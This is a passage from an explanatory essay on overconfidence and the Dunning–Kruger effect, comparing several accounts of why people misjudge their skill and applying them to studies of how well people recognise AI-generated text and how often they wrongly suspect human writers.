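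| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of her answers that she misjudges | 42.5% | 46% |
| Answers she believes are right | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Answers she would believe are right if she misjudged 35%, like a perfect scorer | 8.5 | 8.5 |

A low scorer overestimates her score by a little over 4 marks in grammar and by 4.6 in logic. If she judged answers as well as the best students, she would still overestimate her score by 3.5 marks.

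## The view that new skills lack the tests that would correct us

Even the best scorers on the grammar and logic tests seem to have misjudged many of their answers, and nobody had told them which ones were wrong. Another account is that people overrate themselves because their surroundings don't provide this kind of correction while they are learning.

People who have never learned to swim usually know that they can't, because they have tried or have seen how long it takes others to learn. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* to explain why we have at least a rough idea of most of our abilities. A new skill may have no standard test, no established way of teaching it and no institution that checks how well people do it, which leaves people with nothing reliable to base their intuition on. At best, Milička and colleagues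 write, people will have no opinion of how good they are, and at worst they will have unrealistic expectations that nothing corrects.

This missing-anchor account overlaps with the Bayesian one, but it also explains why people have so little evidence about their own ability, which the Bayesian account simply assumes. Both imply that feedback should make people's self-assessments realistic, even without training in the skill.

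The lack of an anchor alone doesn't explain why people so often rate themselves too high, because someone with no evidence could just as easily guess too low. It explains only why their self-assessments are inaccurate. The account also needs something that pushes estimates upwards, and Dunning's 2011 chapter describes several candidates.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

One possible reason people overrate their competence is that they can see what they have done but not what they have left out. Dunning gives the example of a couple making their home safe for a baby. They put a gate on the stairs and wonder whether to cover the electrical sockets. It never occurs to them to tie up the window blind cords, which could strangle a child, so they finish their list and conclude that the house is safe.

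Dunning and Deanna Caputo tested this with Boggle, a game in which players look for words in a four-by-four grid of letters. People spent three minutes on each of three puzzles and then rated how well they had done. Some puzzles contained many more words than others. People rated themselves more highly the more words they found, but the number they missed had no effect on their ratings. On average they thought they had missed 18 words when they had missed 154, and their guesses were unrelated to the actual number. After seeing the full list of words, they rated their ability lower. In a follow-up study, people who learned what they had missed bet less money on beating another student.

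The follow-up result is harder to interpret than the gap between 18 and 154. Everybody misses most of the words in a Boggle grid, so someone who has missed 154 may still be better than her opponent. The players had misjudged how many words there were to find, but they could still have been right about their rank.

Caputo and Dunning found the same lack of awareness in people with years of training. They asked psychology graduate students from across the United States to criticise the methods of four studies with varying numbers of planted flaws. When the students rated their own performance, they did not account for the flaws they had missed. After learning about those flaws, they rated their skill in research methods lower, except for the skills they used in their own research.

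### Knowledge borrowed from elsewhere

People may also hold a wrong belief that feels like knowledge. Many say that a ball rolling out of a coiled tube will keep curving, although it will go straight. In a survey about welfare in the United States, people who thought it took up 15% of the federal budget were as confident as those who gave the correct figure of 1%. Such misbeliefs resemble the wrong grammar rules that the dual-burden account relies on, but many last because nothing in daily life contradicts them. Few people, for example, ever have to predict the path of a ball leaving a coiled tube.

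People with no belief about a subject can still form one from what they know about other things. Dunning calls this "reach-around" knowledge. The clearest evidence comes from overclaiming, or claiming to know about things that don't exist. In 2003, Paulhus and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with 150 topics, 30 of which the researchers had made up. People claimed some knowledge of 44% of the real topics and about 25% of the invented ones.

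Paulhus and colleagues saw overclaiming as a way of making oneself look good. Dunning thinks that much of it comes from honest guesswork, and a study of invented brands supports him. People were more willing to claim knowledge of "Yamijitsu" stereos and "Barjolet" cheeses than of "Thompson" drill bits. The first two names suggest Japanese electronics and French cheese, which most people know something about, whereas "Thompson" gives no clue about drill bits. A general wish to impress would not explain this difference.

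The form of the question also affects how much people claim to know. When pollsters asked about two fictitious laws, an "agricultural trade act" and a "monetary control act", about 36% of people gave an opinion on each. When the pollsters explicitly offered "don't know" as an answer, the figures fell to 11% and 14%. So most of those who gave an opinion when it wasn't offered may have felt they were expected to answer, without believing they knew anything about the law.

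A little teaching can lead people to claim knowledge they don't have, by giving them related ideas to draw on. In his October 2025 talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Dunning described asking students about legal-psychological concepts that he and his colleagues had invented. After a course on psychology and law, 83% of the students claimed some knowledge of these concepts, far more than in a class on another subject, and some of the difference remained two years later. A longer education seems to have the opposite effect. Dunning cites surveys in which highly educated people gave more opinions than others on real issues and fewer on fictitious ones.

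People also judge their performance by what they already believe about their abilities. Dunning and Joyce Ehrlinger gave students ten reasoning questions, telling some that the test measured "abstract reasoning" and others that it measured "computer programming skills". The students generally thought they were good at abstract reasoning and bad at programming. Those told it was a reasoning test estimated that they had answered 10% more questions correctly and ranked themselves 12 percentile points higher, although both groups did equally well. In a later version, the label made no difference if students heard it only after finishing the test, so it seems to have changed how the questions felt as students answered them. People's opinion of their ability at a new task may therefore depend on which familiar skill they think it resembles.

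### When people admit that they don't know

If borrowed knowledge makes people overrate themselves, they should be modest when they have nothing to borrow. Dunning calls this a threshold condition. Few people would offer to perform a triple bypass on a friend, because they couldn't imagine the steps. But many football fans, after years of talking about the game, think they could manage the team better than its manager, and some people will rewire a house after watching a neighbour do it once. This explains why unfamiliarity alone doesn't make people overconfident, and why the worst case is a new skill that looks like something they already know.

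Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022), in *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, provide evidence of how low the threshold can be. They asked 198 American online workers who had never flown a plane to imagine having to land a small commuter plane because its pilot was incapacitated. About half first watched a silent video, 3 minutes and 44 seconds long, of two pilots landing a plane, filmed from behind without showing what their hands were doing. A retired airline pilot called the video "100% useless" as instruction.

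| Average confidence (0 to 100) | Without the video | With the video |
|---|---|---|
| Landing the plane without dying | 29.4 | 37.8 |
| Landing it as well as a pilot could | 15.7 | 25.3 |

The participants knew that landing a plane is hard, and rated the expertise it takes at about 4.4 out of 5 whether or not they had seen the video. The most common answer to the question about surviving was zero, as the threshold condition predicts. But the average was well above zero even among those who hadn't seen the video, so many people must have based their confidence on something else, perhaps films or computer games.

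The video raised confidence in surviving by 8.4 points, but the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 16.5. An experienced pilot put a novice's chance of surviving at 10–15%, and Jordan and colleagues treat participants' higher ratings as overconfidence. That comparison is loose because a rating of 30 on a scale from "not at all confident" to "very confident" doesn't necessarily mean a 30% chance. The researchers also told participants to answer within a couple of seconds and go with their gut feeling. The difference between the two groups is better evidence of overconfidence than either group's ratings alone, since nothing in the video could have improved anyone's chances.

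### Confidence after a few successes

A little experience of a new task can make beginners judge their own ability less accurately. Carmen Sanchez and Dunning tracked this process in *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), which reports six studies. In four of them, people learned to make judgments from several imperfect clues, for example by diagnosing "zombie diseases", which were fictitious and so new to everyone, from physical symptoms. A passage by Dunning and a co-author, reproduced in HotAir's *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022), explains that participants decided whether each imaginary patient was healthy or sick and learned after every case whether they had been right. The symptoms were helpful but never conclusive, so even a good diagnostician would sometimes be wrong.

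At first, people were rightly unsure of their diagnoses. After only a few correct ones, their confidence rose far above their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning call this a "beginner's bubble" and attribute it to theories that people formed too eagerly from a handful of cases. Later cases contradicted some of these theories, and confidence stopped rising for a while as accuracy slowly improved. Then confidence started rising again.

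These people became overconfident even though they received immediate and accurate feedback on every case. This is a problem for any simple version of the missing-anchor account, in which feedback is all that people need. One possible explanation is that they drew conclusions from too few cases. Someone who guesses between "healthy" and "sick" has a 1 in 16 chance of being right four times in a row, so about 6 of every 100 people who were only guessing would get their first four cases right. Each would have good reason to think she had found the rule. Feedback corrects her only once there is enough of it to tell a sound theory from a lucky one, which takes many cases when the clues are imperfect.

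In the other two studies, Sanchez and Dunning looked for the same pattern in financial literacy. Self-rated literacy rose sharply among young adults, levelled off among older ones and rose again in late adulthood, while actual literacy increased slowly and steadily with age. These studies compared people of different ages, so some of the differences may reflect when people were born. Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* describes an analysis by Joana Gonçalves de Sá and colleagues of four large surveys from the United States and Europe, spanning 30 years. People who knew a fair amount about science were the most overconfident, rather than those who knew least.

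The order in which beginners meet easy and hard examples also affects how they judge their own ability. In a 2026 experiment, Jackson Cate and colleagues told people that many kanji, the characters used in written Japanese, look like what they mean. Everyone then guessed the meanings of a series of kanji, starting with either the easiest or the hardest. Those who started with the easiest thought they had done better and were more confident that they could cope with future tasks, such as understanding a Japanese recipe. Most teachers start with easy cases for good reasons, but a beginner who stops there will have seen only examples that make the skill look easier than it is.

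Some beginners are overconfident from the start. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) reports eight experiments on judgments that also involved several clues. Participants were overconfident almost throughout, even after a warning that the tasks were difficult. The threshold condition may reconcile the two sets of results, because people start with almost no relevant knowledge of an invented disease, but when a judgment resembles something familiar, they have a theory before they see a single case.

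The beginner's bubble resembles a popular online drawing labelled "the Dunning–Kruger effect", in which confidence peaks among people who know very little. McIntosh and Della Sala point out that this drawing is fictional and doesn't come from Kruger and Dunning's data. The 1999 studies compared people with different scores at one moment, whereas Sanchez and Dunning followed people as they learned. People could go through the bubble whether they ended up good or bad at the task.

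### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes between environments that teach people accurate intuitions and those that don't. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains that what he calls a "kind" environment gives accurate and reliable feedback, while in a "wicked" one the feedback is missing or biased. Hogarth's example of a kind environment is weather forecasting. A meteorologist knows a lot about how weather systems develop and has plenty of current data. If she forecasts rain for tomorrow, she will soon find out whether she was right.

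Feedback can be accurate and still mislead if people learn a skill in one setting and use it in another. A later paper on kind and wicked environments treats learning something and applying it as two separate settings (Brooker recommends the paper to engineers in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, 2019). The kanji experiment shows why the difference matters, since feedback on the easiest characters would be perfectly accurate, but a beginner would learn little from it about reading a recipe.

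Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar view, although Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment and Klein had studied professionals, such as firefighters, whose intuitions were often excellent. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be predictable, with stable links between the cues a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with quick and clear feedback. They concluded that a person's confidence in an intuition is an unreliable guide to its accuracy.

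An environment can be predictable without being certain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the best moves still improve her chances over time. Practice cannot make anyone better at predicting the toss of a fair coin, though a person on a lucky streak may feel that it has. The conditions also apply to experts, who can have real skill in one part of their job and only the feeling of skill in another part where they never find out how their decisions turned out.

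Almost everybody has practised detecting lies since childhood, usually with poor feedback. Suppose a manager hears 100 excuses in a year, 20 of them lies, and can't tell which. She challenges 20 more or less at random, and on average 4 of these are lies and 16 are true. The 4 liars confess. The 16 honest employees protest, but a liar would protest too, so she doesn't count these challenges as mistakes. She never hears any more about the 16 lies she believed.

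| Her judgment | Lies | True excuses | What she finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 4 | 16 | 4 confessions and 16 denials that prove nothing |
| Believed | 16 | 64 | Nothing |

The only clear results she gets are four successes. After ten years she will remember about forty liars she caught and no definite failures, although she has done no better than chance. More experience would make her more confident but no better at spotting lies. She could find out how good she is only if somebody established the truth about every excuse, including the ones she believed, and compared it with her judgment at the time.

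This example suggests why poor feedback should push self-assessments upwards, which the missing-anchor account initially left unexplained. A person who is more likely to learn of her successes than her failures will overrate herself if she reasons sensibly from what she has seen. The Boggle players had a milder form of this problem, since they had a list of the words they had found but not of those they had missed.

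### People who had teachers and tests

One objection is that people overrate themselves even when they have teachers. Dunning describes a 2004 study by Barnsley and colleagues in which medical interns performed seven common procedures while their tutors watched. The tutors used a checklist that the hospital's experienced doctors and nurses had agreed on, which set out what an intern had to do to work unsupervised and to be good enough to teach others.

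All the interns thought they knew venipuncture, or drawing blood from a vein, well enough to teach it. Only 10% of the tutors agreed, and they judged that nearly half the interns still needed supervision. 80% of the interns felt ready to teach how to insert a catheter into a male patient's bladder, but none of the tutors thought they were, and they judged that about half needed supervision. These interns had a medical education, an agreed standard and experts close at hand, so on the simplest reading of the missing-anchor account, they should have judged their own skills more accurately.

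But a learner can have a teacher without having someone watch and correct each attempt. An intern who draws blood on a ward can see whether the tube fills. If she handles the needle in a way that risks infection, the patient may never fall ill, or may fall ill days later on another ward, and she is unlikely to hear about it. She therefore gets good feedback on whether she drew the blood but very little on whether she did it safely. If a formal assessment, which covers both, shows that she overrates herself, her opinion may still be reasonable given the feedback she gets in her daily work.

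A study of first-year nursing students fits this explanation. They dressed a wound and then watched a video of themselves with an instructor, looking for mistakes that could have contaminated the wound. On average, the students noticed about three mistakes and the instructors more than six. The students caught 92% of the errors that instructors saw in using gloves, but only 15% of those in handling swabs and 24% of those involving cleaning solutions. The students watched the same video as their instructors, so they had the evidence and the chance to review it. They seem to have learned the rules about gloves but not those about swabs, so the dual-burden account fits their errors with swabs well.

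Repeated exams are a harder case for this view, since every student gets a mark. Dunning cites a study of a psychology course in which strong students predicted their marks more accurately from one test to the next, while weak students stayed too optimistic. Economics courses have produced the same result. In *Persistent Miscalibration for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback*, a study of an introductory biology course, practice tests didn't fix inaccurate predictions among either low or high achievers. *Medical Trainees and the Dunning–Kruger Effect* advises supervisors of struggling, overconfident doctors that feedback from several sources is necessary but often not enough.

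Some of this optimism may be about future performance rather than past performance. A student who got 50% on the last test may know exactly how badly she did and still expect 70% on the next, because it covers new material and she intends to work harder. Her prediction will probably be wrong. People can also decline to act on bad news. When Dunning and his colleagues told business students their scores on a test of emotional intelligence and offered them a half-price book on the subject, 64% of the top quarter wanted it, compared with 19% of the bottom quarter. Dunning attributed this to ego in a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, though some of the low scorers may have cared less about the subject.

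Chess players have about as good a check on their ability as any skill offers. Their Elo ratings, calculated from the results of their games, predict how often one player will beat another. In the same talk, Dunning described a new study in which players believed that their ratings understated their true ability, by up to 180 points on average. By the standard Elo formula, a player who really was 180 points better than her rating would take about 74% of the available game points against opponents with that rating. A few players may have been right, because ratings lag behind ability when a player is improving quickly, but most players can't be 180 points better than their results. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* reports that the more expert players judged themselves more accurately.

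The chess players probably knew their ratings and thought they deserved higher ones, so a missing test can't explain their error. The ratings may still have limited the size of the error. A club player might overrate herself by 180 points, but she has lost too many games to think she is a grandmaster.

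## How well people recognise AI text, and how well they think they do

A reader who decides that an AI wrote an email seldom finds out whether she was right. Researchers have measured how accurately untrained readers recognise AI text, and some have also asked how confident they were.

### Close to guessing

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Average accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%, but the lowest figure came from 20 language instructors judging translations and the highest from two poets judging poetry. Most results were close to chance, which is 50% when there are two equally likely options.

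Text was the hardest to judge. All three results for voices were clearly better than chance, as were three of the seven for images, but only two of the 24 for text. Both involved everyday writing. In one, 576 Hungarian readers correctly judged whether a person or an AI had written a narrative 66% of the time. In the other, 21 women chatted with a person or an AI, and their accuracy was 85% when the researchers had warned them that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% when they hadn't. For writing that people use to judge the author's competence, such as application statements, manuscripts and essays, average accuracy was 58%.

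Ramos's standard for "clearly better than chance" is strict because each reader counts as one observation, however many texts they judged. Two people who rate applicants to a physical therapy programme recognised 97% and 99% of AI-written personal statements, but a study with only two raters can't meet the standard even if both are always right. The review is therefore good evidence that the average reader does little better than guess, but it doesn't rule out slight skill in many people or great skill in a few.

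AI texts can differ measurably from human ones even when people fail to recognise them. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) counted features such as function words and phrase patterns in 450 Japanese public comments, 350 of them by AI. A program using these counts classified 99.8% of the comments correctly. The researchers then showed eight of the comments to 403 Japanese adults. Seven were by AI, and the readers attributed these to an AI 44% of the time, to a human 43% and to neither 13%. They mostly explained their choices by surface impressions such as unnatural phrasing.

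### Confidence in judging product reviews

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, compared people's accuracy at spotting fake reviews with their confidence. They took 25 genuine Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had ChatGPT write 25 fake ones. To make the fakes convincing, they studied how real customers write, then told the model to vary the length, keep the tone casual and include some misspellings. Then 288 British adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and ethnicity, judged whether each of the 50 reviews was real or fake and rated their confidence in each answer.

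Participants were right 50.8% of the time. They judged 65.8% of the real reviews to be real, but also 64.2% of the fakes, so the first figure shows little skill. They mostly distrusted praise, and were more likely to call a review fake the higher its star rating, whether it was real or not.

Average confidence was 67. Meng and colleagues call this overconfidence, but they don't say what the points on the scale meant, so a rating of 67 may not mean a 67% chance of being right. Whatever the points meant, more confident people were not significantly more accurate. Neither were people who took longer or knew more about AI models.

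Confidence also fell by about 3 points from the first review to the last, while accuracy rose very slightly and levelled off around 51.5%. The gap between how well participants did and how well they thought they were doing therefore barely narrowed over fifty judgments. Participants weren't told whether they were right, so they may have grown less sure as they met more reviews that didn't fit their first ideas. They may also just have been tired.

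Seven AI models from early 2025 judged the same reviews and did no better, with accuracies of 36% to 50% and an average confidence of 86. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) includes a harder task, in which models had to name the person who wrote a text. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more in fewer than 1 in 200 answers.

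Readers in Zaitsu and colleagues' survey were less sure of themselves. Their typical confidence rating for every AI text was 3 out of 6, or "not very confident". But they were more confident about a text by OpenAI's o1 than about one by its older GPT-4o, although they recognised the o1 text only 26% of the time and the GPT-4o text 43% of the time. The survey used one text from each model, so the difference may come from those particular texts rather than from the models.

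Opinion polls also give mixed results. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, few Americans were confident that they could tell AI content from human content (12%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection*). In Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, a 2025 poll that worded the question differently, 57% were at least somewhat confident, but only 16% were "very confident", which is close to Pew's figure. Many people thus seem to rate this ability modestly in general, but feel fairly sure once they notice something about a particular text.

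### Teachers and doctors

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Waltzer, Cox and Heyman (2023) showed 69 teachers and 140 students pairs of essays, one by a high school student and one by ChatGPT. The teachers picked out ChatGPT's essay 70% of the time and the students 62%. Neither confidence nor experience with ChatGPT predicted who would be right. Teachers normally have to judge an essay on its own, which is harder than comparing two side by side.

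Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, had teachers judge separately whether each of four essays was written by AI. ChatGPT had written two of them and students learning English the other two, with one weak and one good essay from each. The teachers rated their confidence from 50% ("I guessed") to 100% ("very sure"), so their confidence can be compared with their accuracy. In the first study, 89 trainee teachers in Germany were right 49% of the time and about 77% confident. In the second, 200 mostly experienced teachers were right 55% of the time and about 80% confident.

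The published figures make it possible to calculate how confident the experienced teachers were when they were right and when they were wrong.

| Essay | Correct verdicts | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, by a student | 83% | 82% | 73% |
| Weak, by ChatGPT | 11% | 75% | 84% |
| Good, by a student | 63% | 79% | 78% |
| Good, by ChatGPT | 64.5% | 76% | 82% |

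Across all four essays, these teachers averaged 79% confidence when they were right and 81% when they were wrong. They were more confident when they attributed an essay to a student than when they attributed it to an AI. They were wrong most often about the weak ChatGPT essays, because they assumed that poor writing must be human, and they were most confident when they made that mistake.

These essays came from an early version of ChatGPT, but specialists judging text by newer models have done no better. In *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026), eight urologists, seven of them still in training, read 60 abstracts from their own field. Fifteen were the published originals, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote 15 more, one per paper. The urologists recognised 62.4% of the human abstracts and 49.3% of the AI ones, with the AI figure ranging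 from 40% for Claude to 57% for GPT-5.5.

The urologists rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 56% of their verdicts. They were right in 52% of those verdicts and 53% of the rest. They also agreed with one another about which abstracts AI had written no more often than they would have by chance. If several had been good at the task, they would have agreed more, because they would often have been right about the same abstracts.

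*Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?* (Wraith, Carnegy and colleagues, 2025) found that educators had some skill. Each of 28 medical educators read four reflections on clinical experience and decided whether a student or an AI had written them. They got 2.7 right on average, when guessing would give 2. It helped that every reflection opened with a passage they knew was by a student, so they could compare its style with the rest. The researchers recorded the educators' reasoning but not their confidence. Many took spelling mistakes as a sign of a student and flawless grammar as a sign of AI. Some attributed long sentences to students and others to AI.

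### Whether the dual-burden account fits

Readers of AI text are often overconfident, but that alone doesn't support the dual-burden account. The account can explain their overconfidence only if readers differ in actual skill and the less skilled overestimate themselves more. They must also do so because they are worse at telling which of their verdicts are right (error detection).

The usual Dunning–Kruger graph, which groups people into quarters by score, can't establish any of this when accuracy is near chance. Suppose a large group of readers judge 20 texts, half of them written by AI. All of them are guessing, but each expects to get 13 right. Luck alone will spread their scores around an average of 10.

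| Quarter | Average score | Expected score | Overestimation | Average score on a second set of 20 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 7.2 | 13 | 5.8 | 10 |
| Second | 9.3 | 13 | 3.7 | 10 |
| Third | 10.7 | 13 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Top | 12.8 | 13 | 0.2 | 10 |

The bottom quarter seems to greatly overestimate its score and the top quarter seems to estimate its own almost perfectly, although nobody has any skill. If the same people judged 20 more texts, every quarter would average 10 correct and overestimate its score by 3. A second set of texts is therefore a simple way to check whether high scorers on the first were skilled or lucky.

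The product-review study is close to this example. Individual accuracies had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and guessing on 50 reviews would produce a standard deviation of about 7. If the scores followed a bell curve, the bottom quarter averaged about 41% and the top quarter about 61%. If average confidence were 67% in every quarter, a graph would show the bottom quarter as 26 points too confident and the top quarter as only 6, even though most of the difference in their scores was luck.

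Luck also makes the missing correlation between confidence and accuracy harder to interpret, because when scores are mostly luck, even a real link between skill and confidence will look weak. By a rough calculation from those standard deviations, a true correlation of .2 would appear as about .1, which a study of 288 people could easily fail to detect. So the study shows that the group as a whole was bad at the task, but it doesn't show that the few better readers were unaware they were better.

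Some readers seem to be better than others at recognising AI text. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) found that people were better than chance on average, but their accuracy varied substantially. Those with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, were more accurate. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites research in which people who used AI daily for writing were highly accurate.

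Other evidence that people differ in skill is easier to doubt. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, reanalysed the judgments of 390 of the Japanese readers and found substantial differences in accuracy between them. Readers who said they looked at a text's overall structure and originality were right 45% of the time, and those who gave no real reason were right 41% of the time. But seven of the eight texts were by AI, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 88%. Some of the apparent differences in skill may come from how readily people suspect AI.

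Less skilled readers may also overestimate themselves more. In Fleckenstein and colleagues' two studies, trainees were overconfident by about 28 points and experienced teachers, who were more accurate, by about 25. However, the studies also differed in their procedures. Regression to the mean and the Bayesian account both predict this pattern too, so it doesn't favour the dual-burden account.

Error detection would be better evidence, but readers who are guessing have no knowledge to help them tell their right verdicts from their wrong ones. Researchers therefore need readers with some skill to test whether skill helps people detect their own errors. The experienced teachers had a little skill with good essays, which they judged correctly 64% of the time. Yet their confidence in these judgements averaged 77% when they were right and 80% when they were wrong. This counts against the Dunning–Kruger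 account, but only weakly, because each teacher judged only two good essays. McIntosh and colleagues measured people's skill on one set of visual puzzles and their error detection on another, but none of these studies did the same with texts.

The dual-burden account's premise of a shared skill is also weak here, because people can know how to write well without knowing what AI text looks like. In Waltzer and colleagues' study, expertise in the subject of an essay didn't predict accuracy. Doru and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Artificial Intelligence-Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* that experts' accuracy likewise seemed unrelated to their familiarity with a text's content.

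One part of the Dunning–Kruger account still holds. A reader who wrongly believes that AI never makes mistakes will misjudge a clumsy AI essay, and she won't notice her error if she checks her verdict against the same belief. The teachers' high confidence about the weak ChatGPT essays fits this well. Other mistaken beliefs are common. In a Czech experiment, *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, readers expected human texts to be more readable than AI texts until feedback corrected them.

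But experienced teachers held the mistaken belief about weak essays at least as firmly as trainees did. They recognised only 11% of the weak ChatGPT essays, compared with 40% for the trainees, who were closer to guessing. The teachers knew from experience what weak student writing looks like, but that experience hadn't prepared them for a machine that could imitate it. Their overconfidence looks more like Dunning's "reach-around" knowledge, in which people answer a new question with what they know about an old one. It also fits the Bayesian account, since good judges of writing have some reason to expect to be good at recognising AI text too, and nobody has told them otherwise.

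### People wrongly suspected of using AI

Teachers who are too confident that they can spot AI text can end up suspecting honest students. The experienced teachers attributed 27% of the genuine student essays to an AI. At that rate, in a class of 30 students who had all done their own work, a teacher would suspect about eight.

Suppose instead that 20 of 100 students hand in AI-written essays and that a teacher is as accurate as those in the study. She will suspect about 8 of the 20, missing the other 12 or so, and about 22 of the 80 who wrote their own. Roughly three-quarters of the students she suspects will be innocent.

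Good students are at particular risk of being wrongly suspected. The teachers mistook 37% of the better student essays for AI, compared with 17% of the weak ones. Their confidence averaged 78% when they mistook a good student essay for AI and 76% when they correctly identified a good ChatGPT essay. A head of department therefore learns almost nothing about a student's guilt from hearing that a teacher is "fairly sure" about such an essay.

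Other readers also mistake human writing for AI at similar rates. The urologists did so with 38% of the human abstracts, and the shoppers with 34% of the real reviews. Among the medical educators, the figure ranged from 14% to 36%, depending on the topic of the reflection. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms of AI-generated written content*, it was 13 of 18 human texts, excluding another 12 that the raters took for a mixture of human and AI writing. These people knew they were looking for AI, so they may have been more suspicious than in ordinary reading. According to *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, detection software can also wrongly flag human work, with non-native writers of English among those at a disadvantage, and a single percentage in a software report can change how a teacher reads a paper.

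Published authors face similar suspicions. Dibia analysed 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% of them alleged that an AI had written the book. Some reviewers cited concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" to mean little more than "formulaic". Dibia notes that such suspicion can affect sales and that it attaches to a named author whether or not it is accurate.

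Accusing a student also gives the teacher little useful feedback, because the guilty and the innocent will both usually deny it, as with the manager who challenged excuses.

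## What feedback and experience change in recognising AI text

If people misjudge their ability to recognise AI text because nobody corrects them, telling them the answers should help. Milička and colleagues, who proposed the missing-anchor account, tested this in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* with 254 native Czech speakers, most of them young and university-educated.

The researchers took passages from a collection of Czech writing that included blogs, fiction and speech, gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each, and told it to continue in the same style. They then cut GPT-4o's continuation and the original one to about 100 words each, producing 672 pairs of texts matched in topic and style. Each participant saw 17 randomly chosen pairs and three more that tested attention. For each pair, participants said which text was easier to read, which one a human had written,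 and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7.

A randomly chosen group saw the right answer after every pair, while the others saw their results only at the end. Neither group got advice about what to look for.

| | Feedback after each pair | Feedback only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| Accuracy over the course of the experiment | Rose | No reliable change |
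| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Accuracy as confidence rose | Rose slightly, but not reliably | Fell |

On average, people with feedback got about 11 of the 17 pairs right and people without it about 9. With feedback, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% from one pair to the next. A few people without feedback, but nobody with it, were wrong almost every time, probably because they stuck to a bad strategy.

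Feedback hardly changed how confident people were on average, but it changed which answers they were confident about. Without feedback, the odds of being right fell by about 13% with each extra point of confidence, and people who chose 7, the highest rating, were right less than half the time. With feedback, the odds rose by about 9% with each extra point, but this could be chance (p = 0.086). The difference between the groups is more certain, because the gap between the two published slopes is about three times its standard error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback stops confidence from being misleading, but weaker evidence that it makes confidence a useful guide.

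In the earlier example, Ben couldn't have used his confidence ratings to tell which of his answers were wrong. The Czech readers who got no feedback were even worse at judging their own answers, because they were right more often when they felt least sure than when they felt most sure.

### Why the surest readers did worst

Participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. Someone who always assumed this would have been right about 30% of the time, while someone who always identified the easier text as AI would have been right about 70% of the time, which is better than the feedback group's average.

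The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this assumption cost them.

| Group | Accuracy when the human text seemed easier | Accuracy when the AI text seemed easier |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | about 85% | about 43% |
| With feedback | about 82% | about 58% |

Nearly all the benefit of feedback came from pairs in which the AI text was easier to read. People who received feedback still leaned towards the wrong rule, but less strongly.

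Participants also expected AI prose to be stiff and formal. Those who got no feedback were more accurate when GPT-4o's text was heavier in nouns and more carefully composed than the human text, and less accurate when it was livelier. These features did not reliably affect the accuracy of people who got feedback. The belief that AI writes grammatically, which was true of these texts, helped people without feedback.

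A wrong cue can make someone least accurate when she is most confident. Suppose Ana judges 100 pairs of texts, each with one written by a human and one by AI. In 50 pairs, one text is clearly easier to read, and she is sure that a human wrote it. She gets 15 of these right. In the other 50, neither text stands out, so she guesses and gets about 25 right. If she learns that her rule is backwards and reverses it, she will get 35 of the first 50 right, and she can be just as confident as before.

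This matches the Czech results well, but Milička and colleagues didn't test whether ease of reading made people confident. Their analysis accounted for which text each person found easier to read, and accuracy still fell as confidence rose. Either people relied more on ease of reading when they felt sure, or other cues misled them too.

The Bayesian model of Jansen and colleagues can't produce this reversal, in which people are more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, because it assumes that people misjudge whether they answered correctly at most half the time. Random misjudgments can weaken the link between confidence and accuracy but can't reverse it, and an optimistic prior belief raises people's estimates without making them surest of their wrong answers. The model would also need misleading cues that make people wrong about their own answers more than half the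 time on some texts.

A broader Bayesian account could allow for this by including people's beliefs about AI as well as about themselves. If Ana believes that AI writes clumsily, she can reasonably conclude that a human wrote the smoother text. The dual-burden account can explain her error too, just as it can explain the teachers' confident errors about weak ChatGPT essays.

The experiment doesn't distinguish between these accounts. Participants rated their confidence in each answer but never estimated their total score or rank, so we can't tell whether the least skilled overestimated themselves the most. Feedback also improved both their skill and the link between their confidence and accuracy. Both accounts predict the stronger link, either because participants found out how they were doing (the missing-anchor account) or because they were getting better at the task (the dual-burden account).

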